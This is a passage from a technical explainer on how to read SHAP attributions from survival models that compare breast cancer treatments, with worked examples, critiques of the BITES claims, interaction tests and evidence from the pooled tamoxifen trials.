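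For grade, the red dots are patients with grade 3 tumours. In the plot with hormone therapy, their highest SHAP value, not the typical one, is +0.5, a multiplier of 1.65. In a Cox model without interactions, every grade 3 patient would have the same SHAP value for grade. If dots of one colour are spread sideways, the effect of grade depends on the patient's other features. That spread is not evidence of a treatment interaction, because all predictions in the plot are for the same treatment. Vertical spread within a row only keeps the dots from covering each other.

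### Mistaking a patient's prediction for the effect of a treatment

In a waterfall plot, $f(x)$ is the model's output for this patient and $E[f(x)]$ is the base value. *Cloud-based real-time enhancement for disease prediction* uses these definitions but also calls $E[f(x)]$ the intercept, which is generally a different number. Chen and colleagues mix up the labels in the caption of a force plot, which shows the same information as a waterfall plot along a single line. The caption labels the base value $f(x) = 0.078$, but in their text 0.078 is the baseline and 0.355 is the patient's output. The attributions therefore add up to 0.277. This would mean 1.32 times the hazard if the output were a log hazard, but surviving 1.32 times as long if it were the logarithm of survival time.

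It is a more serious mistake to read $f(x)$ as the effect of a treatment the patient received. Chen and colleagues also published a simple risk score with Cox weights, which shows how far apart the two can be. Take a patient with a large tumour (T3), the highest lymph node stage (N3) and a high level of Ki-67 (a marker of cell division), who had both chemotherapy and hormone therapy. With the training patients as the reference, the waterfall plot would contain these numbers:

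| | Log hazard | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Base value, $E[f(x)]$ | −0.19 | |
| Lymph node stage | +1.08 | Red |
| Tumour stage | +0.86 | Red |
| Ki-67 | +0.07 | Red |
| Hormone therapy | −0.27 | Blue |
| Chemotherapy | −0.12 | Blue |
| Patient's score, $f(x)$ | +1.42 | |

The score $f(x)$ of 1.42 is high because of the tumour and the lymph nodes. Both treatments have negative attributions, which lower the predicted hazard, so reading 1.42 as their effect would wrongly suggest that they roughly quadruple it. Chemotherapy's attribution is only −0.12, despite a weight of −0.96, because 87% of the reference patients also had it. For a patient who did not have chemotherapy, the attribution would be +0.84. These attributions are not estimates of what the treatments do, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading them as causal effects.

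The table below assumes the default colours of the SHAP software, except for the network diagrams.

| Plot | Output | Red means | A positive value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeswarm | Log-hazard score | High feature value | Higher hazard (worse) |
| Beeswarm | Survival probability | High feature value | Better survival |
| Beeswarm | Survival time | High feature value | Longer survival |
| Waterfall or force | Log-hazard score | Raises the hazard (worse) | Higher hazard (worse) |
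| Waterfall or force | Survival probability | Raises survival (better) | Better survival |
| Waterfall or force | Survival time | Lengthens survival (better) | Longer survival |
| Waterfall or force | Survival with treatment minus survival without | Raises the benefit | Larger benefit than average |
| Waterfall or force | Treated minus untreated log hazard | Reduces the benefit | Smaller benefit than average |
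| Langbein and colleagues' network, left | Survival probability | Raises survival (better) | Better survival |
| Langbein and colleagues' network, right | Probability of the event at one time | Makes the event likelier at that time | Usually worse, but can reverse at late times |

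## Comparing the attributions for the two treatments

In the BITES plots, grade 3 tumours had higher SHAP values with hormone therapy than without it. At most, this means that the model predicts a smaller relative benefit from the therapy for patients with grade 3 tumours than for similar patients with lower-grade tumours. That benefit can still be large, so the plots do not show that the therapy is bad for patients with grade 3 tumours.

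### Adding a treated arm to the example

The earlier worked example had only an untreated arm. Its log-hazard score starts at 0, with 0.6 added for post-menopausal patients and 0.2 for grade 3 tumours. We now add a treated arm whose score starts at −0.5, with 0.1 added for post-menopausal patients and 0.5 for grade 3 tumours. As before, half of the reference population has each feature, and the two features are independent. We assume for now that both arms share one baseline hazard, so the treated score minus the untreated score is the log hazard ratio.

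For a post-menopausal patient with a grade 3 tumour, the attributions are:

| | Without treatment | With treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Menopausal status | +0.3 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Grade | +0.1 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Patient's score | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

A negative difference means a lower hazard with treatment. Grade has a larger attribution in the treated arm, and this difference of +0.15 reduces this patient's benefit. But the differences still total −0.7, so treatment halves the hazard (hazard ratio 0.50).

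Now let the treated score start at 0 instead of −0.5. The treated base value rises from −0.2 to 0.3, and every treated patient's score rises by the same 0.5. SHAP values measure the distance from the base value, so none of them changes, and every dot in both beeswarm plots stays where it was. The treatment effects are now quite different:

| Patient | Treated score starts at −0.5 | Treated score starts at 0 |
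|---|---|---|
| Pre-menopausal, lower grade | −0.5 (hazard ratio 0.61) | 0 (1.00) |
| Pre-menopausal, grade 3 | −0.2 (0.82) | +0.3 (1.35) |
| Post-menopausal, lower grade | −1.0 (0.37) | −0.5 (0.61) |
| Post-menopausal, grade 3 | −0.7 (0.50) | −0.2 (0.82) |

For the pre-menopausal patient with a grade 3 tumour, treatment goes from lowering the hazard by 18% to raising it by 35%. A reader could not use the plots to distinguish these two situations.

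The plots do show how the hazard ratios of different patients compare. In both columns, the hazard ratio for a grade 3 patient is 1.35 times that of a lower-grade patient with the same menopausal status. We can get this number from the plots by comparing the gaps between the red and blue dots for grade. The gap is 0.5 with treatment (from −0.25 to +0.25) and 0.2 without it (from −0.1 to +0.1). The difference is 0.3, and $e^{0.3}$ is 1.35. Comparing gaps instead of red dots also avoids the shift that mismatched reference patients cause.

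### Where the missing constant goes

When an analyst fits a Cox-type model to each arm separately, the data cannot determine whether the treated score should start at −0.5 or 0. Adding a constant to every score in an arm leaves the partial likelihood unchanged, as the three-patient example showed. An ordinary Cox model therefore has no constant term. A neural network may produce one, but its value is arbitrary.

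The baseline hazard, which the analyst estimates afterwards, makes up for whatever constant the scores happen to have. If all the treated scores are 0.5 too high, the estimated treated baseline comes out lower by a factor of $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, and the predicted hazards are the same as before. The comparison between the treatments has to include both baselines:

$$\log\frac{h_1(t \mid x)}{h_0(t \mid x)} = \log\frac{h_{0,1}(t)}{h_{0,0}(t)} + s_1(x) - s_0(x)$$

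Here $h_{0,1}$ and $h_{0,0}$ are the baseline hazards with and without treatment, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the scores. Schrod and colleagues estimate the two baselines separately, so their plots of the scores leave out the first term on the right. In the example, with both scores starting at 0, treatment harms the pre-menopausal grade 3 patient only if the treated baseline is more than 74% of the untreated one.

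When a separate model is fitted to each treatment arm, the base value that SHAP software prints for each model includes an arbitrary constant, so subtracting one base value from the other does not give the average treatment effect.

The ratio of the baselines can also change during follow-up. Suppose the treated baseline is half the untreated baseline for the first five years and 1.2 times the untreated baseline after that. The pre-menopausal grade 3 patient then has a hazard ratio of 0.67 in the first five years and 1.62 later. Whether treatment is worthwhile depends on how the early gain compares with the later loss.

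An analyst could explain the full log hazard at a chosen time instead of the score. Langbein and colleagues prove that the log baseline hazard then goes entirely into the explanation's constant term. A waterfall plot would include it in the base value. A beeswarm plot would look the same as before, so the analyst would need to print the base values for both arms beside it.

Researchers who use these models do include the baselines when they calculate recommendations. *Personalized chemotherapy selection for patients with triple-negative breast cancer using deep learning* (Yang, Reshetov and colleagues, 2024) combines each patient's log-hazard scores with treatment-specific baselines to get two survival curves.

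### When one set of SHAP values can be subtracted from the other

Explaining the difference between the arms does not always require a new SHAP analysis. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of average predictions, and the weights are the same in both arms. If both analyses use the same reference patients and fill in unknown features in the same way, then

$$\phi_j(f_1 - f_0) = \phi_j(f_1) - \phi_j(f_0)$$

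where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the outputs with and without treatment. This property, called linearity, is one of the axioms that Brockschmidt and colleagues list for Shapley values. It holds even when features are correlated or interact.

Using different reference patients for the two treatments breaks the rule. Suppose 69% of the treated reference patients and 48% of the untreated ones are post-menopausal, as in the subset of the German trial described earlier. In the example, subtracting the attributions for menopausal status then gives −0.28 instead of −0.25. The column still adds up to −0.7 because the difference between the base values changes to compensate, so checking the total would not reveal the error. An attribution of −0.28 would be correct for a reference population that is 44% post-menopausal, which is a lower proportion than in either arm.

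Both outputs also have to be on the scale of the difference that the analyst wants to explain. Subtracting log-hazard attributions explains a log hazard ratio. To explain the gain in five-year survival, the analyst has to compute SHAP values for five-year survival in each arm and subtract those. With a shared baseline survival of 80% and a treated score that starts at −0.5, the post-menopausal grade 3 patient has these values (rounded):

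| | Without treatment | With treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 70.9% | 82.9% | +12.0 points |
| Menopausal status | −7.4 points | −0.9 points | +6.6 points |
| Grade | −2.6 points | −3.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Patient's survival | 60.9% | 78.1% | +17.3 points |

The same works for average event-free time up to a chosen horizon.

The attributions have to be subtracted patient by patient, because a feature can have the same range of attributions in both arms but different effects. In the BITES plots, the attributions for the number of cancerous lymph nodes ranged from about −0.5 to 1 in both arms. But the hazard might rise steeply up to five nodes and then level off in one arm, while rising steadily in the other. A patient with five nodes would then have quite different attributions in the two plots. A beeswarm plot of the differences would show this.

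Comparing bar charts of average absolute SHAP values is even less reliable. Suppose half of the patients have a feature, and its SHAP value in one arm is +0.2 or −0.2 depending on whether the patient has it, with the signs reversed in the other arm. The feature's bars are equally long in both charts, but its attribution to the difference between the arms is 0.4 in size. Predictive features therefore have to be ranked by their attributions to that difference.

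### Subtraction when treatment is an input

In the one-model design, treatment is an input, so the analyst has to decide whether to count it as a feature in the SHAP analysis. Verhaeghe, Ongenae and Van Hoecke (2025) do so in *Causalteshap*. They compute each patient's SHAP values with the treatment input set to 1 and again with it set to 0, then take the difference. Ideally, the difference is zero for a purely prognostic feature. They warn that real differences are rarely exactly zero, because SHAP values for fitted models tend to attribute part of the prediction to noise, so they add statistical tests.

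This version of the subtraction gives smaller numbers. SHAP divides an interaction between treatment and grade equally between the two, so half of it ends up in the row for treatment:

| | Arms explained separately | Treatment as a SHAP feature |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −0.6 | 0 |
| Treatment | | −0.65 |
| Menopausal status | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Grade | +0.15 | +0.075 |
| Total | −0.7 | −0.7 |

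Halving the values matters little to Verhaeghe and colleagues, who want to know whether a feature is predictive at all. But anyone who reads +0.075 as the contribution of grade to the treatment effect will underestimate it by half. The analyst can get the full value by fixing the treatment input at 1 for the patient and all the reference patients in one analysis, fixing it at 0 for all of them in the other, and then subtracting.

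The subtraction itself does not require the base value to be the same for both treatments, although Verhaeghe and colleagues give this as a condition for extending their method to other designs. In the left-hand column, the base values differ by −0.6, the average treatment effect in the reference population.

Other studies explain the predicted benefit directly. *A pseudo-outcome-based framework to analyze treatment heterogeneity in survival data* (2024) applies Kernel SHAP to the estimated effect on survival at a set time. Yang and colleagues use regression instead of SHAP, with the predicted gain in survival time over ten years as the outcome. Their model predicts the most benefit from chemotherapy for older patients with larger tumours and more cancerous lymph nodes. These features also raise the risk of death, so the result could arise even if chemotherapy had the same hazard ratio for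 everyone.

### Three meanings of "interaction"

The word "interaction" has three meanings in these analyses, and only one of them is that the relative effect of treatment varies between patients.

A treatment interaction on the log-hazard scale is a difference in the treatment's hazard ratio between patients who differ in some feature. In the example, grade changes the log hazard ratio by +0.3 and menopausal status changes it by −0.5. We can see these interactions only by comparing the two treatment arms.

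Two features can also interact within one arm. Suppose again that the untreated score has an extra 0.4 for patients who are both post-menopausal and grade 3. The attribution for being post-menopausal is then 0.45 in patients with grade 3 tumours and 0.35 in the others, so the red dots for menopausal status split into two groups. *B-SLIM* (2026), a regression method for treatment effects that vary between patients, gives a formula for such values. For independent features it reduces to

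$$\phi_j = \beta_j x_j^* + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \ne j} \beta_{jk}\, x_j^* x_k^*$$

where $x^*$ is a feature's distance from its average, $\beta_j$ is the feature's own weight and $\beta_{jk}$ is the weight of its interaction with feature $k$. Each feature gets half of every interaction it takes part in. In the example, the weight for menopausal status is 0.8, because half of the patients have a grade 3 tumour and so half of the extra 0.4 counts towards its average effect. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, plus or minus 0.05 for the interaction.

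If the treated score had the same extra 0.4, the dots would split in both plots and every hazard ratio would stay the same. If only the untreated score has the extra 0.4, the treatment effect for the post-menopausal grade 3 patient grows from −0.7 to −1.1. The difference between the arms then has a base value of −0.7 and attributions of −0.40 for menopausal status and 0 for grade. Grade reduces the benefit by 0.3 before menopause and increases it by 0.1 after menopause, but its attribution is zero because these two influences cancel out for this patient in the average over orderings.

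Finally, a change of scale can create an interaction. A treatment with the same hazard ratio for everyone still adds more to five-year survival for some patients than for others, as in the earlier example with a hazard ratio of 0.7. A change of scale can also create interactions between features within one arm.

### Measuring interactions with SurvSHAP-IQ

Ordinary SHAP values merge a feature's own effect with its share of the interactions. Langbein and colleagues separate them with two tools. Survival functional decomposition (SurvFD) is the theory: it writes a prediction as a constant, plus an effect for each feature on its own, plus an effect for each pair beyond the two separate effects, and so on for larger groups. Each part may change over time. SurvSHAP-IQ is the method for calculating the parts, usually stopping at pairs:

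$$F(t \mid x) = \phi_\emptyset(t) + \sum_j \phi_j(t \mid x) + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij}(t \mid x)$$

For a pair of features, the method asks whether learning both changes the average prediction by more or less than the sum of learning each one alone. With only two features, the calculation takes one line. In the untreated arm of the example, without the extra 0.4, the interaction is the average five-year survival with both features known, minus the averages with only menopausal status and only grade known, plus the average with neither known:

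$$60.86 - 63.73 - 68.50 + 70.90 = -0.47$$

percentage points. With more features, SurvSHAP-IQ averages this quantity over sets of the other features.

| | Ordinary SHAP | SurvSHAP-IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Menopausal status | −7.4 points | −7.2 points |
| Grade | −2.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Interaction | | −0.5 points |

As explained earlier, the −0.5 comes only from converting the score to a survival probability. Langbein and colleagues also found such interactions in simulated data. (Their proof for survival probabilities relies on survival being a strictly monotone function of the accumulated hazard. That is not enough by itself, since the logarithm is also strictly monotone and removes the interactions. In the example, the interaction disappears at the moment when baseline survival is about 52%.)

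Such an interaction can change sign over time. In the example, it is +0.7 points once baseline survival has fallen to 30%. An analyst who saw only the survival scale might conclude that menopause and high grade reinforce each other early on and partly overlap later, although the model just adds their effects.

This affects how Langbein and colleagues interpret a model of eye cancer survival. A small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each improved predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. The researchers take this as a sign of redundancy in the model. In the example, a pre-menopausal patient with a lower-grade tumour shows the same pattern at five years, with effects of +7.2 and +2.4 points and an interaction of −0.5. One would have to repeat the analysis on the log-hazard scale to find out whether the eye cancer model treats the two features as redundant.

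Langbein and colleagues conclude that only the log-hazard scale reflects the original interactions without artefacts. Even on that scale, the decomposition returns the exact terms of the score only under certain conditions, such as independent features and a score made up of weighted features and their products. Correlation between features changes how the score is divided among the terms. For one simulated patient, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 without changing the log-hazard function moved a feature's individual effect from −0.53 to +0.33 and its interaction with another feature from −0.72 to −1.59.

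The network diagrams described earlier explain a neural network's prediction for one breast cancer patient. Langbein and colleagues trained the model on microscope images and eight clinical features from 990 patients. Among the clinical features, the absence of cancer in the lymph nodes interacted strongly with having had a lumpectomy, an operation that removes only part of the breast. Langbein and colleagues claim only that this combination reflects a favourable prognosis. The interaction is not good evidence that lumpectomy works better for patients without affected nodes, because the model treats surgery as one more feature and surgeons tend to choose lumpectomy for early-stage cancers.

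They also applied the method to a random survival forest for 144 breast cancer patients with 76 features, 70 of them genetic. None of the 2,850 pairwise interactions ranked among the 76 most important terms. They see this as support for a Cox model without interactions on these data, but the support is limited because a forest trained on so few patients could easily miss real interactions. The forest's C-index was 0.954 on the training patients and 0.726 on patients left out of the individual trees, which indicates considerable overfitting.

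SurvSHAP-IQ can also measure interactions with treatment if treatment is an input to the model. If half of the reference patients were treated, the interaction term for treatment and grade in the one-model version of the example is +0.075 on the log-hazard scale with treatment and −0.075 without it. The difference is +0.15, so the method recovers the half that ordinary SHAP assigns to treatment. The published breast cancer analyses did not compare treatments in this way.

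### Rewording the BITES claims

The BITES plots explain two fitted branches, and fitting alone can make them differ. *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) explains that models fitted separately to each arm may shrink the same effect by different amounts, because the safeguards against overfitting act on each model separately. Suppose being post-menopausal really adds 0.6 to the log hazard in both arms, but the fitted weights are 0.5 in the larger arm and 0.3 in the smaller one. The hazard ratio for treatment would then appear 18% lower after menopause.

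The shared layers in BITES may reduce this problem, but the treated group is still much smaller. Extra shrinkage in the treated branch could therefore help explain why menopause had a smaller effect there, but it would not explain why grade had a larger one.

| Claim by Schrod and colleagues | What the plots can support |
|---|---|
| Hormone treatment reduces the negative effect of menopause | In the fitted model, the hazard ratio for hormone therapy is more favourable for post-menopausal patients than for otherwise similar pre-menopausal ones |
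| Hormone treatment increases the negative effect of high grade | In the fitted model, the hazard ratio is less favourable for patients with grade 3 tumours than for otherwise similar patients with lower grades |
| Comparing the plots reveals that some premenopausal patients may benefit | Nothing about whether a group benefits, because that also depends on the two baseline hazards |

The recommendations show that a less favourable hazard ratio does not necessarily mean harm. The public German file contains 161 patients with grade 3 tumours, but BITES advised against hormone therapy for only about 114 patients of any grade. If the grade column in the data BITES used matches the public file, the model recommended the therapy for at least 47 patients with grade 3 tumours.

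The conclusion could be corrected to read: "In the fitted model, hormone therapy was associated with a greater relative reduction in the hazard of recurrence or death for post-menopausal patients than for otherwise similar patients. For patients with grade 3 tumours, it was associated with a smaller reduction than for otherwise similar patients, or possibly an increase. The SHAP plots do not show which patients would do better without the therapy."

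## Testing whether a treatment interaction is real

SHAP values can show that a fitted model predicts different treatment effects for different patients, but the model may have learned a chance pattern. A weak check compares the pattern with what the model produces from random noise. A much stronger check estimates an interaction term chosen in advance, with its uncertainty interval, in randomised patients. The best evidence comes from many randomised trials analysed together.

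### How precisely a trial can measure an interaction

The number of events limits all of these checks. With arms of equal size and $d$ events, the standard error of a log hazard ratio is about $2/\sqrt{d}$. The German data contain 299 events, which gives a standard error of 0.12. An estimated hazard ratio of 0.75 would have a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.94.

An interaction is the difference between two log hazard ratios, one for each subgroup. If the subgroups are equal, each has only half of the events, which doubles the variance of its log hazard ratio. Subtracting one from the other adds the two variances:

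$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{4}{d/2} + \frac{4}{d/2}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With 299 events, the standard error of the difference in log hazard ratios between the two subgroups is 0.23, so the 95% interval extends 0.45 either way. Even if the estimated hazard ratios were identical, the true hazard ratio in one subgroup could plausibly be 0.64 to 1.57 times that in the other.

The German subgroups are unequal in size, which makes the estimates less precise. If a share $p$ of the patients received the treatment, a share $q$ is in the subgroup, and the $d$ events are spread in proportion to patients, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{d\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$.

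| Interaction with hormone therapy | Standard error | Ratio of hazard ratios needed to exclude "no difference" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal arms, equal subgroups | 0.23 | Above 1.57 or below 0.64 |
| Menopausal status in the German data | 0.24 | Above 1.61 or below 0.62 |
| Grade 3 in the German data | 0.28 | Above 1.75 or below 0.57 |

Real differences are often smaller than this. Suppose a treatment has a hazard ratio of 0.6 in one half of the patients and 0.8 in the other. A trial with 299 events would have about a 24% chance of finding a significant interaction, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,500 events. If the interaction were significant in the smaller trial, the estimated difference in log hazard ratios would be at least 0.45, while the true difference is 0.29.

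BITES learned from the Rotterdam data, which have more events (965) but a smaller share of treated patients (22%). In these data, the interaction between treatment and menopausal status has a standard error of about 0.16, so chance alone could make the effect of menopause differ by 0.3 between the two branches, even in a simple Cox model.

### A pre-specified interaction term

The direct test is a product term in a Cox model. For the two BITES claims, the log-hazard score would be

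$$s = \gamma w + \beta_1 m + \beta_2 g + \delta_1 m w + \delta_2 g w + \dots$$

where $w$ is 1 for treated patients, $m$ is 1 for post-menopausal patients, $g$ is 1 for grade 3 tumours, and the dots stand for the other features. The exponential of $\delta_1$ is the hazard ratio for hormone therapy in post-menopausal patients divided by the hazard ratio in pre-menopausal patients with the same grade.

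In the earlier worked example, $\delta_1$ was −0.5 and $\delta_2$ was +0.3. If the German data gave exactly these estimates, the ratio would be 0.61 for menopausal status (95% interval 0.38 to 0.98) and 1.35 for grade (95% interval 0.77 to 2.36). Although both estimates are sizeable, there would be only borderline evidence that menopausal status interacts with treatment, and it would remain unclear whether grade does.

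To pre-specify the test, the analyst writes down the features, cut-offs, scale and the rest of the model before looking at the outcomes. An analyst who runs independent tests on six features, none of which has a real interaction, has about a 26% chance of finding at least one significant interaction at the 5% level. With two planned tests, the intervals should be slightly wider, and in the example the interval for menopausal status would then include 1.

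The German patients' outcomes were not used to compute the SHAP values, so those outcomes can still be used to test the hypotheses that the plots suggested. The test would be weaker for menopausal status, because the trial stopped randomising pre-menopausal patients to tamoxifen partway through.

A significant result in one subgroup and a non-significant one in another do not establish an interaction. Suppose the treatment effect is identical in both, with a hazard ratio of 0.7, but one subgroup has 200 events and the other has 100. The p-values would be 0.01 and 0.07. The Stockholm reanalysis that Schrod and colleagues cite found a significant benefit only in lower-grade tumours. A reader needs the confidence interval for the difference in treatment effect between grades to judge whether the benefit depends on grade.

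When there are too many candidate features to narrow down in advance, a model can include all their interactions with treatment and shrink the weak ones towards zero. *B-SLIM* does this and gives an interval for each interaction as well as Shapley values. It was fitted to data from 5,018 patients with diabetes in a randomised trial of canagliflozin, a drug that lowers blood sugar. The drug reduced blood sugar more in patients who started with higher levels and less in older patients. Both results held after the intervals were widened to account for multiple comparisons. With smaller training samples, the model moved towards predicting the same effect for everyone.

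The reliability of these intervals depends on whether the model assumes the right shape for the effect. In simulations where the true benefit followed a steep S-shaped curve, the model's 95% intervals contained the patient's true effect 91% of the time with 250 patients, but only 42% of the time with 3,000. The model wrongly assumed a straight line, and more data narrowed the intervals around that line. The method also needs a continuous, uncensored outcome, so it can't yet replace a Cox model.

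### Whether attributions find the right features

Testing attributions requires data in which the predictive features are known. In *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022) took real features from four datasets, including one of gene activity in 9,659 cancer patients, and simulated the treatments and outcomes. A random fifth of the features affected the outcome equally with and without treatment, another fifth affected only the untreated outcome, another fifth affected only the treated outcome, and the rest had no effect. The predictive features were therefore the two fifths that affected only one of the outcomes.

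They then trained neural networks to estimate treatment effects and calculated how much of the attribution went to the predictive features:

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{patients}} \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{pred}} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ to one patient's estimated treatment effect, and $n$ is the number of test patients. In the worked example, the attributions to the difference between the arms were −0.25 for menopausal status and +0.15 for grade. If only menopausal status really changed the effect, this patient's score would be 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. In the benchmark, a model that spread its attributions evenly would score about 0.4, so a score near 0.4 means the attributions carry almost no information.

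Three conditions lowered the scores:

- **Strong prognostic features.** As the researchers made the predictive effects weaker relative to the prognostic ones, the scores fell towards 0.4 and prognostic features took more of the credit. This happened even though treatment was random. Weak predictive effects are thought to be the usual situation in medicine.
- **Nonlinear effects.** Scores fell for every method as the outcomes became less linear, and the networks again confused prognostic features with predictive ones.
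- **Confounding.** Scores generally fell as treatment depended more strongly on the features. They fell most when patients who stood to benefit more were likelier to get the treatment, because each arm then contained less variation in the features that mattered.

One of the networks in the confounding experiment, CFRNet, has the same layout as BITES and a similar balancing penalty. When treatment depended on expected benefit, the penalty could lower the score substantially because it removed information about the features that determined the effect. An analyst who explains BITES should therefore repeat the analysis with ITES, the version without balancing, to see whether the same interactions appear.

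The one-model design had the lowest attribution scores throughout. But when predictive effects were weak, it also had the smallest errors in the estimated effects, because predicting nearly the same effect for everyone is then almost right. SurvHTE-Bench, the survival benchmark by Noroozizadeh and colleagues described earlier, ranks methods by how well they estimate effects, so we can't use its rankings to tell which design identifies the right features. Since no method was best throughout, an interaction that appears with only one kind of model deserves little trust.

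Crabbé and colleagues used another attribution method, Integrated Gradients, for their main results, but SHAP gave nearly identical results. Their benchmark has no censoring, and none of its features is both prognostic and predictive, whereas menopausal status and grade may well be both. It also measures average performance over many simulated datasets, so it cannot show whether a particular feature in a particular study really interacts with treatment.

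### Comparing a feature with random noise

Causalteshap, the method by Verhaeghe and colleagues, does give such a verdict. It starts from the subtraction described earlier, in which treatment is an input to a single model:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the model on 70% of the patients.
2. For the other 30%, compute SHAP values with treatment set to 1 and again with it set to 0.
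3. For each feature, test whether the two sets of SHAP values differ in their mean or in their spread.
4. Subtract one set from the other, ignore the signs, and test whether the differences are larger than those of the random column.

A feature counts as predictive if it passes step 4 and at least one of the two tests in step 3. (Anyone programming the method should start from the published code. The written rule for step 4 selects features with a large test statistic, but in the paper's own application the selected features have small ones.)

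Verhaeghe and colleagues tried this on 18 simulated relationships with between 100 and 10,000 patients. Precision, the share of selected features that were predictive, mostly stayed above 0.95. Recall, the share of predictive features that the method found, depended heavily on the number of patients and the strength of the prognostic effects. In one simulation, five features each had a prognostic weight of 3, and treatment added 1 to the outcome if a specific one of the five was positive. The method found that feature only with more than 2,500 patients. When the prognostic weights were 10, it missed the feature even with 10,000 patients.

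The German trial had 686 patients, and censoring leaves less information per patient than these simulations had. A feature that fails the test in such a small study could still change the treatment effect. Performance also varied more on simulated outcomes built from real features. Precision fell to about 0.7 in one of these datasets when the noise was strong.

A positive result is also limited because the tests treat the SHAP values of different patients as independent observations, although they all come from one fitted model. Explaining more patients makes the p-values smaller without making the model any more accurate. The random column shows how the model uses one useless feature, but a chance pattern in a real feature can be larger. The analyst has to refit the model to bootstrap samples to measure the uncertainty in the fitted model.

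Confounding can also produce false positives. Verhaeghe and colleagues give an example in which a feature affects the outcome and largely determines who gets treated, while treatment has the same effect on every patient. The model has few or no patients to compare at the extremes of that feature, so the test can wrongly select the feature as predictive.

### Confidence intervals for Shapley importance

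*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) defines a feature's importance by the true treatment effects in the population instead of by one model's predictions. It then tests whether that importance is zero for everybody.

Since nobody observes a patient's treatment effect, they construct a substitute for each patient:

$$\psi = \hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x) + \frac{2a - 1}{\hat g(a \mid x)}\left[\,y - \hat\mu_a(x)\,\right]$$

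Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, $a$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, $y$ is the observed outcome, and $\hat g$ is the estimated probability of the treatment the patient received. The last term corrects the predicted effect using the model's error for this patient, with more weight if the treatment was unusual for someone with those features.

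Suppose a model predicts five-year survival of 70% with treatment and 62% without it. A treated patient who survived five years, and who had a 50% chance of being treated, gets a value of 0.08 + 0.30/0.5 = 0.68. A single value means little, but the average over similar patients estimates their treatment effect. The method then computes Shapley values from these averages, smooths the Shapley values, and uses bootstrap samples to test whether they differ from zero by more than chance.

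In simulations with 250 to 2,000 people, the test kept false positives close to the intended rate, but it often missed real effects in the smaller samples. The researchers also applied it to 597 previously infected participants in a randomised trial of a COVID-19 vaccine. They found clear evidence that two of six characteristics, country and the level of neutralising antibodies before vaccination, changed the vaccine's effect on antibody levels. People who started with low levels gained more.

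This is a better basis for a claim about patients than a plot of SHAP values, but it has three limitations here. The published version needs an uncensored outcome. It also measures effects as differences in the average outcome, so if the outcome is five-year survival, the number of lymph nodes could have real importance even if the hazard ratio were the same for everyone. Finally, it uses conditional Shapley values, so a significant result for menopausal status might be due to age.

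To separate the two, Morzywołek and colleagues also test whether a feature adds anything once all the others are known. But if two features are almost interchangeable, neither adds much once the other is known, so both can appear unimportant.

### What the randomised tamoxifen trials found

For hormone therapy in breast cancer, an analyst can check a model's interactions against data from far more randomised patients than either dataset contains. *Relevance of breast cancer hormone receptors and other factors to the efficacy* (Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, 2011) combined the individual records of 21,457 women from 20 trials comparing about five years of tamoxifen with none. Among the 10,645 women whose tumours had oestrogen receptors (ER-positive), tamoxifen reduced the recurrence rate to 0.53 times that of the control group in the first five years and 0.68 times in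 the next five. There was no further difference after ten years.

The group published the log-rank statistics for each subgroup, which can be used to calculate how much the rate ratios differ. In the table's last column, a ratio below 1 means that the first-named subgroup had the larger relative benefit. All rows except the first cover only ER-positive disease.

| Comparison | Rate ratios | Ratio of the two (95% interval) |
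|---|---|---|
| ER-positive and ER-poor | 0.62 and 0.97 | 0.64 (0.57 to 0.72) |
| Poorly differentiated and moderately or well differentiated | 0.52 and 0.61 | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.16) |
| Aged 55–69 and under 45 | 0.54 and 0.63 | 0.86 (0.73 to 1.02) |
| Four or more affected lymph nodes and none | 0.56 and 0.60 | 0.94 (0.78 to 1.12) |
| Progesterone receptors present and absent | 0.63 and 0.60 | 1.05 (0.90 to 1.23) |
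| With chemotherapy and without | 0.67 and 0.56 | 1.21 (1.06 to 1.38) |

The clear interaction is between tamoxifen and oestrogen receptor (ER) status. Tamoxifen had no apparent effect on recurrence in ER-poor disease. The evidence for this interaction comes from 5,863 recurrences. A trial with 299 events would detect an interaction of the same size only about half the time, even if its arms and subgroups were equal in size.

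An early trial, *Controlled trial of tamoxifen as a single adjuvant agent in the management* ("Nolvadex" Adjuvant Trial Organisation, 1988), reported that tamoxifen's benefit did not depend on menopausal status, grade or ER status. The pooled trials contradict the finding on ER status, so the findings on menopausal status and grade are not strong evidence either.

Receptor status is a good test case for the BITES model because its interaction with hormone therapy is well established. An analyst who computes SHAP values for the difference between the model's two branches should find that hormone therapy lowers the hazard more in patients whose tumours have oestrogen receptors. If the model misses this interaction, its findings on menopause and grade deserve little weight.

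The pooled result for grade is in the opposite direction to the BITES plots. Poorly differentiated tumours, which correspond roughly to grade 3, had a slightly larger relative benefit, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). The interval excludes the worked example's ratio of 1.35 in the unfavourable direction, but not a small disadvantage for high-grade tumours. The trials recorded no grade for 3,148 of the 3,871 women whose cancer recurred, so this comparison uses less than a fifth of the recurrences. It also leaves out ER-poor tumours, which both datasets used for BITES include.

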